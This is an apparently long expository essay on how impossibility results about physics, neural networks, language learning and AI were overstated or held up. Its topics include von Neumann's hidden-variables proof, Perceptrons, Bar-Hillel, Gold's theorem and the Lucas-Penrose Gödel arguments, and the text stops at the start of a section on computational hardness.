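Historians and physicists still disagree about how much of the overstatement was von Neumann's own. Bell told a magazine in 1988 that the proof was "not merely false but foolish". Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, replied that Bell had misread it. Bub reads the additivity rule as a definition. Since nobody can measure *x* and *y* together and add the results, von Neumann had to say what their sum means, and he defined it as the quantity whose average is always the sum of the two averages. He then assumed that the operators of quantum mechanics represent all such quantities. The theorem shows that no hidden-variable theory can preserve this match between quantities and operators.

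In Bohm's theory, a measurement need not reveal a value that the particle already had. In one of his examples, a particle in a closed box is at rest, but measuring its momentum gives a nonzero value because the measurement sets the particle moving. Bohm agreed that von Neumann's conclusion held for the kind of hidden variable it covered, but thought this kind "excessively narrow".

Dieks added evidence from von Neumann's text. Its introduction describes hidden variables as incompatible with "certain qualitative basic postulates of quantum mechanics", which is a conditional claim. Later von Neumann warned against announcing "the absolute end of causality" and allowed that quantum mechanics might be false. Von Neumann also went to a talk by Bohm and raised no objection. Dieks thinks Bell relied too heavily on the last sentence of a longer passage. In that sentence, von Neumann wrote that quantum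 mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for a non-statistical description to be possible.

Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, were not persuaded, because von Neumann's assumptions also allow the sum to be defined as the quantity corresponding to the sum of the operators. Under that definition, the additivity of averages is a real assumption, and one can drop it for the hidden subgroups while keeping the rest of quantum mechanics. Von Neumann blamed the link between quantities and operators and did not consider this alternative.

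The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. In Bell's small theory, an electron's hidden values sum to −2 or 2, while the diagonal magnet always gives 1.41. Bub and Dieks would conclude that the magnet does not measure the sum. Bell, Mermin and Schack hold that it does, but that sums do not behave additively for single electrons. Both views describe the same arrangement, and under either one the theorem leaves Bohm's theory possible. Golub and Lamoreaux (2024), in *Hidden Variables*, blame the English edition, in which von Neumann promises to "prove" something about hidden parameters where the German verb, *prüfen*, means "examine". The translation can explain only a little, since Hermann and Born could read the original.

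Von Neumann's readers overstated his theorem more than he did. De Broglie, who had invented the counterexample, later admitted that he had thought the theorem was more general than it was. But von Neumann's summary, which ended with a strong sentence, made that mistake easy to make.

Work on the subject continued after the popular reading collapsed. Bell also examined a result of Andrew Gleason's that requires additivity only for quantities that can be measured together, yet still seems to exclude hidden variables for all but the simplest systems. He found another, unstated assumption in it, that the result of a measurement does not depend on which other measurements accompany it. He also proved a theorem about theories in which distant objects cannot influence one another instantly. Bohm's theory is not a counterexample to this theorem, because it allows such influences. By 1982 Bell thought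 that only the proofs about instant influences between distant objects still mattered outside special formalisms.

### Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. A neural network is made of many simple units and learns by adjusting the connections between them. Rosenblatt's Mark I perceptron had a grid of 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and 8 output units. Each intermediate unit received signals from at most 40 sensors through fixed connections. Learning changed only the connections from the intermediate units to the output units. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed machines of this type in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

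An output unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *t*, and otherwise 0. With two inputs, each 0 or 1, a single unit of this kind cannot compute "exclusive-or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. If the weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂, the unit would have to meet four conditions:

| First input | Second input | Required output | Condition |
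|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

If both weights exceed *t*, their sum exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* is at least 0. The unit therefore outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, but it should output 0. No choice of weights avoids this error, so training cannot fix it.

One extra unit solves the problem if it switches on only when both inputs are 1 and has a weight of −2 at the output. If each input also connects directly to the output unit with a weight of 1, the output unit receives a total of 1 when one input is on and 0 when both are. A threshold of 0.5 then makes it switch on only when exactly one input is on.

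Minsky and Papert extended this kind of reasoning to whole images in their main theorems. They proved that a perceptron can determine whether the number of active sensors is odd or even only if at least one intermediate unit receives signals from every sensor. The Mark I had a limit of 40 connections, so it could not have done this for all 400 of its sensors.

They also considered whether a perceptron can recognise that a figure is all in one piece. A two-piece figure that is too wide for any single unit to take input from both ends can be drawn so that changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces. Suppose the left change adds *a* to the output unit's total and the right change adds *b*. Since no unit takes input from both ends, making both changes adds *a* + *b*. Each change alone has to lift the total above the threshold, so *a* and *b* are both positive,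 and making both changes lifts the total even higher. The perceptron therefore classifies the two-piece figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or argument again, with the ends of the figure as the two inputs.

These proofs are correct and concern perceptrons with one layer of adjustable connections and intermediate units that each see only a small part of the image. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with the participants, Olazaran (1991) found that people widely took the proofs to show that neural networks in general were useless. Minsky and Papert gave this reading some encouragement in the book by offering an "intuitive judgement" that extending the work to several layers would be "sterile", though they presented this as something for further research to confirm or reject. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in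 1970 that their machine was "not at all what a Perceptron enthusiast would consider a typical Perceptron".

Neural-network researchers already knew that extra layers removed some of the limits, but they lacked a good way to train networks with several layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that works backwards from the errors at the output to calculate how each connection should change. It needs units that respond gradually instead of switching on at a threshold. Developers use the same basic method to train today's large language models, which have many layers. The 1969 theorems still hold, but the judgement about several layers was wrong.

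In the usual version of the story, the book also killed the field for more than a decade. The evidence that Olazaran collected makes this doubtful, at least as a complete explanation:

- By the mid-1960s two of the main groups had already moved on, Bernard Widrow's to signal processing and the one at the Stanford Research Institute to a robot called Shakey, which relied on explicit symbols and rules.
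- Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main source of money, remembered that Rosenblatt was failing to attract more funds "well before" the book appeared. That office typically had 40,000 to 50,000 dollars for a project. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it did not back him.
- American science funding as a whole grew more slowly from about 1965, and from 1970 the Mansfield Amendment required military research money to serve a direct military need.
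- Marshall Yovits, also of the Office of Naval Research, thought that a large perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the day.

Denicoff and Yovits were recalling events from about twenty years earlier, and both had an interest in making the funding decisions look reasonable. Dating Minsky and Papert's influence from the book's publication also understates it, because they had been arguing against perceptrons since the early 1960s, partly because they worried that the field was absorbing money and effort. The book probably made a decline that had already begun much harder to reverse. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built AI from symbols and rules, could cite the "absence of specific competing hypotheses" in support of their own approach.

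Both sides therefore overstated the theorem's effect. Opponents of neural networks extended a theorem about shallow machines to deep ones, and later supporters exaggerated the harm it had done to neural network research. In an essay excerpted by Daily Papert as *One AI or Many?*, Papert complained that the standard history had given him a part in a "romantic story".

### Bar-Hillel on machine translation

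The philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel became the first full-time researcher on machine translation in 1951. In 1960 he published a survey with an appendix entitled "A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic, High Quality Translation". In it he argued that machines could not feasibly translate to the standard of a competent human translator without a person editing the result.

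Bar-Hillel's argument rested on one example. A boy named John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." English speakers realise at once that this pen is an enclosure for small children, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. A translator into German or French has to choose between two different words, and the grammar of the sentence is no help. Bar-Hillel asserted that no "existing or imaginable" program could make the choice correctly.

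Bar-Hillel anticipated two replies. The first was that enough surrounding text would settle the meaning, which he called a prejudice. The second was that researchers could give the machine an encyclopaedia as well as a dictionary. He dismissed this as "utterly chimerical", because people know an endless number of facts and can infer new ones whenever they need them.

Bar-Hillel's argument was not a mathematical proof. He showed that good translation sometimes requires knowledge of the world. He then claimed that no machine could have such knowledge, because the task looked hopeless if people had to write the facts down one by one. His pessimism was reasonable for the systems of 1960. In 1966, a committee advising the American government found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and public funding in the United States fell sharply. The committee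 based its findings on costs and the quality of actual output, so it did not need Bar-Hillel's stronger claim.

Bar-Hillel's stronger claim failed because of a method he did not consider. By training on enormous amounts of text, modern systems learn many of the associations he thought somebody would have to supply. Leading language models recognise that the box is in a playpen and can explain why. In 2020 Martin Popel and colleagues asked people to compare English news stories with Czech translations, without telling them which came from a machine. The judges rated the system's translations as more faithful to the meaning than a professional agency's, but found the agency's Czech more fluent. That system is now several generations old. Machine translation remains weaker for languages with little written text, but Bar-Hillel had not limited his claim to those.

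Bar-Hillel himself overstated the result, largely by calling it a "demonstration". He would have been correct if he had written instead that he could see no way to give a machine the necessary knowledge. His practical advice, that researchers should aim for machines that assist human translators, suited the decades that followed.

### Gold's theorem and the learning of language

In 1967 the mathematician E. Mark Gold published *Language Identification in the Limit*, a paper on when a learner can identify a language from examples alone. In his model a language is a set of strings of symbols, and the learner knows which languages are possible. It receives an endless list that eventually includes every string of the true language and contains no others. After each string, it guesses a language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

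Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a collection that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. The same reasoning applies to a simpler collection in which the "strings" are whole numbers. One language contains all whole numbers, positive and negative. Each of the others contains all the numbers from some starting point upwards, where the starting point can be 0, −1, −2 and so on.

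1. Show the learner 0, 1, 2 and so on until it guesses "from 0 upwards". It has to do so eventually, or it would fail when that language is the true one.
2. Now show it −1, followed by more positive numbers, until it guesses "from −1 upwards", as it must for the same reason.
3. Continue with −2, −3 and so on.
4. The complete list contains every whole number, so the correct answer is "all whole numbers". But the learner has changed its guess infinitely often and never settled on it.

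A learner who guesses too large a language never sees an example that contradicts the guess. Gold also showed that this difficulty disappears, for a very wide range of languages, if somebody tells the learner which strings do not belong.

Linguists and psychologists found this suggestive, because parents rarely correct children's grammar systematically. Many writers later cited the theorem as proof that children must be born with knowledge of grammar. Gold had been more careful, suggesting that the possible human languages might form a much smaller collection than linguists assumed, that children might receive corrections in a form nobody had recognised, or that the order in which they hear sentences might be restricted in some way. Only the first of these resembles an innate grammar, and even then the theorem doesn't establish what narrows the collection. It could be a general preference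 for simple patterns rather than anything specific to language.

Gold's model is also harsher than childhood in one respect, because an adversary may arrange the examples to mislead the learner, as in the numbered steps above. In 1969 James Horning showed that if examples arrive at random, with probabilities that the grammar determines, a learner can identify grammars from a large class that can't be learned in Gold's setting. The model is easier than childhood in another respect, because it gives the learner unlimited time and examples. As with von Neumann, most of the overstatement came from readers. In 2004 the philosopher Kent Johnson reviewed cognitive scientists' claims about the theorem and found several of them to be false.

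In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan kept Gold's adversary but changed the task. Their learner only has to produce new strings, all of which must belong to the language from some point on, and it does not have to name the language. In the example with numbers, the learner can do this easily by outputting a number larger than any it has seen. That number belongs to every candidate that could still be true, although the learner may never find out which one is true.

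Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the same is possible for any list of infinite languages that includes the true one. At each step, the learner considers one more language from the list. A language is consistent if it contains every example so far. The learner keeps each consistent language that lies inside all the consistent languages earlier on the list, and outputs a new string from the last one kept.

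This works because the learner discards any language listed before the true one once a true string appears that the language lacks. After a finite time, every remaining language before the true one contains all of the true one, so the learner keeps the true language permanently. Any language it keeps from further down the list lies inside the true one, so the learner's output is correct. Comparing infinite languages directly may be impossible for any algorithm, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan also gave a version that only checks whether particular strings belong to particular languages.

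Gold's theorem and this one are both true, and their models differ mainly in what counts as success. Generation is easier partly because the learner may leave out most of the language. In the number example, it never has to produce a negative number. A speaker who used only a small, safe part of English would pass this test but would not know English in the ordinary sense. The result therefore doesn't prove that language models have learned what children learn, but it does show that a language can be impossible to identify and still possible to produce correctly.

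### Limits that have held

Other impossibility results have survived decades of effort. Nobody has found an algorithm that solves the halting problem, and nobody will, because Turing's 1936 proof covers every algorithm. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no general method can divide an angle into three equal parts with compass and unmarked ruler alone. Amateurs still submit attempts, all of which contain errors. However, a method known since antiquity works if the ruler has two marks on it.

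Claude Shannon's 1948 theorem about communication has had a more demanding test, since whole industries would profit from beating it. Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity. Below it, suitable codes can make errors as rare as anyone likes. Above it, no code can. For one common type of noise the capacity in bits per second is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *B* is the range of frequencies available, *S* the strength of the signal and *N* the strength of the noise. An old telephone connection had a range of about 3,000 hertz, and if the signal is a thousand times stronger than the noise, *C* is about 30,000 bits per second. Engineers spent decades closing in on Shannon's limit, and codes from the 1990s came within a small fraction of it, but none went past.

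Yet home internet connections over the same copper wires now carry millions of bits per second. This is consistent with Shannon's theorem, which sets a limit for a channel with a given frequency range and noise. Engineers made *B* much larger by using frequencies that the telephone network's filters had cut off. Someone who had cited Shannon in 1990 to show that household telephone wires could never carry films would have been wrong, because the 3,000 hertz range came from equipment at the exchange, not from the wire.

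### Why these cases give no base rate

Bell was skeptical of impossibility proofs but did not dismiss them all. He ended his 1982 paper by praising those who suspect that "what is proved by impossibility proofs is lack of imagination". The same paper made an exception for a group of proofs, of which his own was the most famous, about influences between distant objects.

People often retell failed impossibility claims because they make good stories. Claims that hold get little attention after a while, because engineers and mathematicians stop attempting the impossible thing. Suppose people had made 100 such claims, of which 80 held and 20 failed. If later writers retell half of the claims that failed but only one in twenty of those that held, readers will hear of ten that failed and four that held, and will estimate the failure rate at 71 per cent when it is really 20 per cent. The four cases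 described at length here are subject to the same bias, since they are among the best-known failed claims.

The failure rate also depends on what is counted. The theorems of von Neumann, Minsky and Papert, and Gold have all held, so the rate for theorems is zero, but it is 100 per cent for the popular readings of those theorems together with Bar-Hillel's argument. Refutation can also take decades. Bohm's counterexample came twenty years after von Neumann's book, and convincing machine translation came more than half a century after Bar-Hillel's appendix. It is therefore too early to count a claim from 2025 as having held merely because it has not failed.

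The same caution applies to sceptics' lists of optimistic forecasts about AI, which are not random samples either. Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and the forecast became famous for failing.

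## Do Gödel's and Turing's theorems limit machines more than people?

The oldest formal impossibility claim about AI starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Its defenders argue that for any machine, there is some truth of arithmetic that it cannot prove but people can recognise, and that minds are therefore not machines. Turing replied to a version of this argument in 1950, and philosophers and logicians have since worked out in detail where it fails.

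### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel's theorems concern any formal system *F* that meets three conditions:

- *F* is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial.
- An algorithm can list the axioms of *F*.
- *F* contains enough arithmetic, roughly the basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

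The first theorem is that some true statement about whole numbers has no proof in *F*. The second is that *F* cannot prove its own consistency.

The first theorem fails if any one of these conditions is dropped. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it misses no truths. The collection of all true statements about whole numbers is consistent and complete, but no algorithm can list it. Koellner notes in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) that Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms. This is possible because it cannot express enough arithmetic.

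Gödel assigned numbers to statements and proofs, which turned claims about what *F* can prove into claims about numbers. He then constructed a statement *G*, now called the Gödel sentence of *F*, that is true exactly when *F* has no proof of *G*.

1. Suppose *F* proves *G*.
2. *F* can check any finite calculation, including the check that this proof is correct. So *F* also proves that a proof of *G* exists.
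3. That amounts to the denial of *G*. *F* has now proved both *G* and its denial, so *F* is inconsistent.
4. Therefore, if *F* is consistent, it has no proof of *G*, and *G* is true.

The debate about minds is mainly about the "if" in the last step. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, explains that ordinary arithmetic can prove "if *F* is consistent, then *G*". *F* can therefore prove this too, but it cannot prove its own consistency, because the two proofs together would give a proof of *G*.

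Any machine that prints theorems corresponds to a formal system, and any formal system to such a machine. Gödel's theorems therefore apply to both.

### The arguments of Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas gave the best-known early version of the case against machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so a formal system can represent everything that it produces as true.
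2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person can see that the Gödel sentence is true. (This is the disputed step, because it requires knowing that the system is consistent.)
4. For any machine, there is therefore something that a mind can do and the machine cannot.
5. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

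An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a rule for adding such sentences indefinitely would have one. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the opponent specifies a machine and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence. In a later retrospective, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) conceded that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies to machines more directly, but still thought that Gödel's offered something more.

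Lucas claimed only that no single machine could do everything a mind can. He accepted that people might build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and that machines could outdo people in many respects. His argument is therefore consistent with a machine that surpasses every living mathematician but cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His version concerns the methods that mathematicians share:

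1. Suppose that mathematicians establish truths by following some algorithm.
2. They can know that the algorithm is sound, meaning that it endorses only true statements. (This is the disputed step. Soundness implies consistency.)
3. They can therefore know that its Gödel sentence is true.
4. The algorithm cannot establish this, so they are not following it after all.

Penrose argued in his 1994 book that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm". He went further and proposed that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. He looked for these processes in the poorly understood area between quantum and classical physics.

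### Knowing that a system is consistent

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called this argument "the Mathematical Objection". He replied that its supporters had merely asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that outdoing one machine does not mean outdoing all machines at once, because another machine may get the answer right.

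Lucas replied that the issue was whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better, and that an opponent has to name one particular machine. This answers Turing's point about other machines, but it does not prove that people are free of the limits the theorems place on machines.

Lucas acknowledged that to assert a Gödel sentence outright, we must be able to say that the system is consistent, and that "there is no absolute proof of this". He answered that people give up contradictions when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would produce any statement at all and would be a poor model of a mind. His answer gives a reason to expect a good model of a mind to be consistent, but no way to find out whether a given machine is consistent.

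Experts have been wrong about whether a formal system is consistent. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms from which Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, had tried to derive arithmetic. If someone who shared Frege's confidence had known Gödel's method and declared the Gödel sentence of Frege's system true, they would have been wrong. The sentence is true only if the system can't prove it, and every sentence can be proved in an inconsistent system.

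In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam made the standard objection in response to a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. A person who studies a machine can prove that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this as well. To prove the Gödel sentence itself, the person would also have to prove that the machine is consistent, and there is no reason to think anybody can do that for a complicated machine.

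Koellner uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to show how hard it can be to judge whether a formal system is consistent. Adding the hypothesis to the usual axioms of arithmetic gives a system that is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and when Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was. No algorithm can judge the consistency of every system, so an argument that assumes people can do so assumes its own conclusion.

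Penrose needs people to judge only the system that captures their own reasoning. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) supposes that there is such a system and that it is sound. According to Chalmers, we could then prove that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but we could not prove that the system is consistent. This would not be surprising, since the system might be as complex as a brain.

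Penrose argued that we would recognise the system as sound because it would consist of axioms and rules that mathematicians find obviously correct. Chalmers replied that it might instead be a simulation of an entire brain or a neural network, which receives a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can translate such a system into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as hard to understand as the original. Brain scans would not help Penrose either, because they would give people information from outside the system, which a machine could also use without contradiction.

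In his reply, Penrose (1996) accepted that an algorithm whose soundness nobody can recognise is logically possible, but called it far-fetched. He argued that natural selection could hardly have produced one, because our ancestors had no use for subtle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory. This is a plausibility argument rather than a theorem, and developments in AI have weakened it. Large neural networks now prove research-level theorems, although nobody programmed the rules of mathematics into them and nobody can determine from their billions of parameters which statements they would classify as true. Because they make mistakes, they are not examples of the sound algorithm Penrose had in mind, but they show that a general training process can produce advanced mathematical ability in a form that people cannot inspect.

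Penrose answered the objection that mathematicians also make mistakes by saying that they can correct those mistakes. He was concerned with what mathematicians can perceive in principle, and he thought that regarding mathematical reasoning as fundamentally unsound puts all of science in doubt. But an argument about idealised mathematicians, who eventually correct every error, does not show that AI cannot match real ones.

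The logician Feferman found it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer, but he thought Penrose's argument did nothing to show that it isn't. He listed technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*, most of which Penrose accepted, but judged that they did not defeat the argument by themselves. He was more troubled by Penrose's account of how people come to accept a Gödel sentence, which Penrose connected with grasping what a system is about and seeing that its axioms are true. Logicians can often show instead that a system is consistent if some other, more trustworthy system is. This takes no special insight into mathematical reality, though they still have to trust the second system.

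### Gödel's weaker conclusion

Gödel himself claimed less than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he argued that at least one of two statements must be true:

- The human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine".
- There are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof a human mind could conceive would settle them.

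Suppose some formal system proves exactly the statements that people can, in principle, prove. If people can prove only truths, the system is consistent, so there is a truth it cannot prove. People cannot prove this truth either, because they can prove only what the system proves.

Gödel believed that the first statement was true and the second false, but he did not think he could prove it. He told the philosopher Hao Wang that a theorem-proving machine might be equivalent to human mathematical intuition. In that case, people would not know which machine it was, or would not know that it worked correctly. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf reached a similar conclusion about Lucas's argument in 1967. He thought it shows at most that if I am a machine, I cannot know which one.

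It is also an open question whether absolutely unsolvable problems exist. In Wolchover's *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, the logician Rachael Alvir points out that Gödel's undecidable statements are undecidable only relative to one system, and that a larger system can settle them. She argues that the theorems alone do not establish whether there is a question that cannot be settled in any acceptable system.

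Koellner formalized this debate. He considered an ideal mind that knows every truth of elementary logic, draws every consequence of what it knows, knows only truths, and knows what it knows. No real person comes close, since most truths of logic contain more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner granted these powers to make the task of Lucas and Penrose as easy as possible. He then used results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson to compare three claims.

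| Claim | Result under these assumptions |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly the mathematics that the ideal mind can prove. | No contradiction follows (Reinhardt). |
| The ideal mind can know that there is such a machine. | No contradiction follows (Carlson). |
| There is a particular machine that the ideal mind can know to be the one. | A contradiction follows (Reinhardt). |

A mind could know that it is equivalent to some machine without knowing which one, just as a detective can know that one of the guests stole a necklace without knowing which guest did. Lucas and the early Penrose needed to refute the first claim in the table, but their reasoning refutes only the last. Reinhardt's first result shows that no argument from the same assumptions can refute the first claim. Gödel's either-or conclusion, however, can be proved from those assumptions.

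### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which most critics overlooked. It does not require anyone to examine a system and find it sound. In simplified form, it runs:

1. Suppose that a formal system *F* captures all the methods by which I can establish mathematical truths. Call this supposition "I am *F*".
2. My methods are sound, so *F* is sound, and so is the larger system *F*′ that results from adding "I am *F*" to *F*.
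3. Therefore the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true.
4. *F*′ cannot prove this sentence.
5. But I have just established it from the supposition that I am *F*, and *F*′ should capture everything that I can establish in this way.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not *F*. The same reasoning applies to every other formal system.

Chalmers took this argument more seriously than the first. He found the problem in the second step, where the reasoner claims to know that its own methods are sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's critics, he showed that a similar claim leads to a contradiction without any mention of machines. Let *S* be the sentence "I do not believe *S*", and suppose someone claims to know with certainty that their beliefs are consistent.

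1. If I believed *S*, I could notice that I believed it. I would then believe both that I believe *S* and that I do not, so my beliefs would be inconsistent.
2. I know that my beliefs are consistent, so I do not believe *S*.
3. That is what *S* states, so *S* is true, and I now believe it.
4. My beliefs are therefore inconsistent after all.

The reasoner could be a person, a computer or a soul. Chalmers concluded that we may be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty, and that Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption for the contradiction.

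Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner gives verdicts only on statements of the form "this program never halts", which include Gödel sentences but not *S*. He argued that a reasoner restricted in this way can trust its own verdicts, and that his argument still works.

Logicians who tried to write out Penrose's argument in full have not confirmed it. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, found that it seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, which makes its premises inconsistent, and that the usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or require further assumptions. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, constructed a system with suitable notions of truth and provability in which Gödel's either-or conclusion is provable but Penrose's argument fails. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports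 that no consistent theory can express the argument straightforwardly, and that a modified version is valid in one theory but depends on a pathological feature.

Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, observes that no argument for the non-computability of cognition is as widely accepted as Turing's proof about the halting problem. He infers that there is no known logical reason why AI should not match human intelligence. That is a fair summary, but it does not establish that AI will do so. Feferman, for example, rejects these arguments but still doubts that the mind is a computer.

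### The human comparison

Turing's reply suggests a useful check for any argument that machines cannot do something, including arguments that don't rely on Gödel. If every premise is still true when "person" replaces "machine" throughout, but people can do the thing in question, the argument is invalid.

No algorithm solves the halting problem for every program, but this does not show that AI can never write reliable software. As far as anyone knows, people cannot solve it for every program either. Consider a program that lists the consequences of the standard axioms of set theory and stops if it finds a contradiction. Most mathematicians expect it to run forever, because a century of work has turned up no contradiction, but they cannot prove this from those axioms unless the axioms are inconsistent. People still write reliable software, because they choose programs that they can analyse.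 Writing reliable software therefore does not require the ability to decide whether every program halts, and this holds even if human minds are not machines.

The check does not refute an argument with a premise that is true only of machines. Lucas's first premise is that everything a machine can produce as true is represented by a formal system, and he denied that this holds for people. Replying that people have Gödel sentences too assumes that people are formal systems, which is the point in dispute. Such differences can be real. A theorem about systems that learn only from text, for example, need not apply to children, who also see, touch and receive answers to their questions. But anyone who relies on a difference has to provide evidence for it. Lucas's argument requires that people can recognise the consistency of any machine that matches them in other respects, and he had no evidence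 for this.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* discusses a sentence that C. H. Whiteley proposed in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." It puts Lucas in the machine's position without assuming that he is a machine. If he asserts the sentence, he contradicts himself, but everyone else can see that it is true and say so. Lucas could object that it is not a statement of arithmetic and that "assert" is vague. Even so, the example shows that missing a truth that outsiders can see is not by itself a sign of an inferior mind.

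The check also does not affect conclusions that are true of people as well, such as that no AI will ever solve the halting problem for every program.

### A theorem about trusted systems

In 1947 Turing told the London Mathematical Society that a machine cannot be intelligent if people expect it to be infallible. He added that the relevant theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to infallibility. Panigrahy and Sharan proved a precise version of the first remark in a 2026 paper in the proceedings of the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing. Their paper concerns systems that never give a wrong answer but may abstain, and that some group of people assumes to be accurate.

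Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they do not try to separate people from every possible AI. The disputed step in the older arguments was the claim that a person can see that a system is consistent. The corresponding step in the new theorem is an explicit assumption they call trust, which may rest on proof, testing or both, and may be mistaken.

One of their tasks is to decide whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input. For an AI system *A* that always finishes, the difficult program resembles Contrary, the program in Turing's proof. It runs *A* on the program's own code, loops forever if *A* answers "well-behaved", and otherwise stops. An accurate *A* cannot answer "well-behaved", because the program would then loop forever. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts *A* can work this out.

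A more elaborate program covers systems that may run forever. It takes as input another program *P* and a supposed record of *A* running on *P*.

1. If the record is not a genuine run, or does not end in the verdict "well-behaved", the program stops.
2. Otherwise it runs *P* on the same input and alters the result. If *A* is accurate, *P* is well-behaved and this step finishes too.
3. So if *A* is accurate, the program always stops.
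4. Suppose *A* could give the verdict "well-behaved" on this very program. Somebody could then feed the program its own code and the record of that run. It would call itself with the same input again and again and never stop, so the verdict would be wrong.

An accurate *A* therefore never gives the correct answer. The proof also covers systems that make random choices. Panigrahy and Sharan have related results for planning and for finding routes through networks.

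*A* may be able to prove that if *A* is accurate, the program is well-behaved. But if *A* then gives the verdict "well-behaved", that verdict becomes false. A person who assumes *A* is accurate can give the same verdict without making it false, because the program does not respond to that person's verdict. A second AI system that assumes *A* is accurate can do the same, so this advantage is not specific to people.

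Suppose Alice never makes a false prediction, and her friend Bob trusts her completely. An engineer builds a lamp that lights up only if Alice predicts that it will stay dark. She cannot make this prediction, because it would be false. Bob therefore knows that the lamp will stay dark, and he can say so. By the theorem's standard, Alice does not reason at a human level. This example shows that a human can fail the theorem's definition of "human-level", though it does not refute the theorem, which is about systems that somebody can write down as a program.

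Under that definition, a system is disqualified if it cannot solve even one instance that a person can provably solve. Panigrahy and Sharan defend this by analogy to chess, arguing that if most players could easily solve certain positions and a supposedly human-level system could not, the system would lack some part of human cognition. But the programs in the proof, unlike chess positions, contain the system's own code and are designed to make one of its answers false. A looser standard, such as matching experts on 99.9 per cent of the programs they have to check, would avoid the impossibility.

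Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that once AI systems are general-purpose, programs that call the system checking them might be plausible. That seems right, since much software now calls AI models. However, an ordinary program of this kind does not do the opposite of whatever the model predicts about it. An attacker could write one that does, but the system could abstain and leave the case to a different checker. Training the system to recognise the program would help only with that program, because an attacker could build a new one around the improved system, just as Lucas could find a new Gödel sentence.

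The result depends equally on treating trust as an assumption. If *A* is inaccurate, it may call the difficult program "well-behaved" and so send it into an endless loop. Bob, reasoning from his trust in *A*, would make the same mistake. Without that trust, he could prove only that the program is well-behaved if *A* is accurate, which *A* might also prove. Real users usually lack that trust, or should. They may have good evidence that a system is rarely wrong, but testing cannot show that it will be right on every input.

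## Do computationally hard problems put a ceiling on AI?

The theorems of Gödel and Turing concern problems that no algorithm can solve in full, however long it runs. Other sceptics point to problems that are solvable but intractable. They argue that most tasks worth doing are intractable, so extra intelligence helps very little, and machines that catch up with people will not get far ahead of them.

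### Naam's arithmetic

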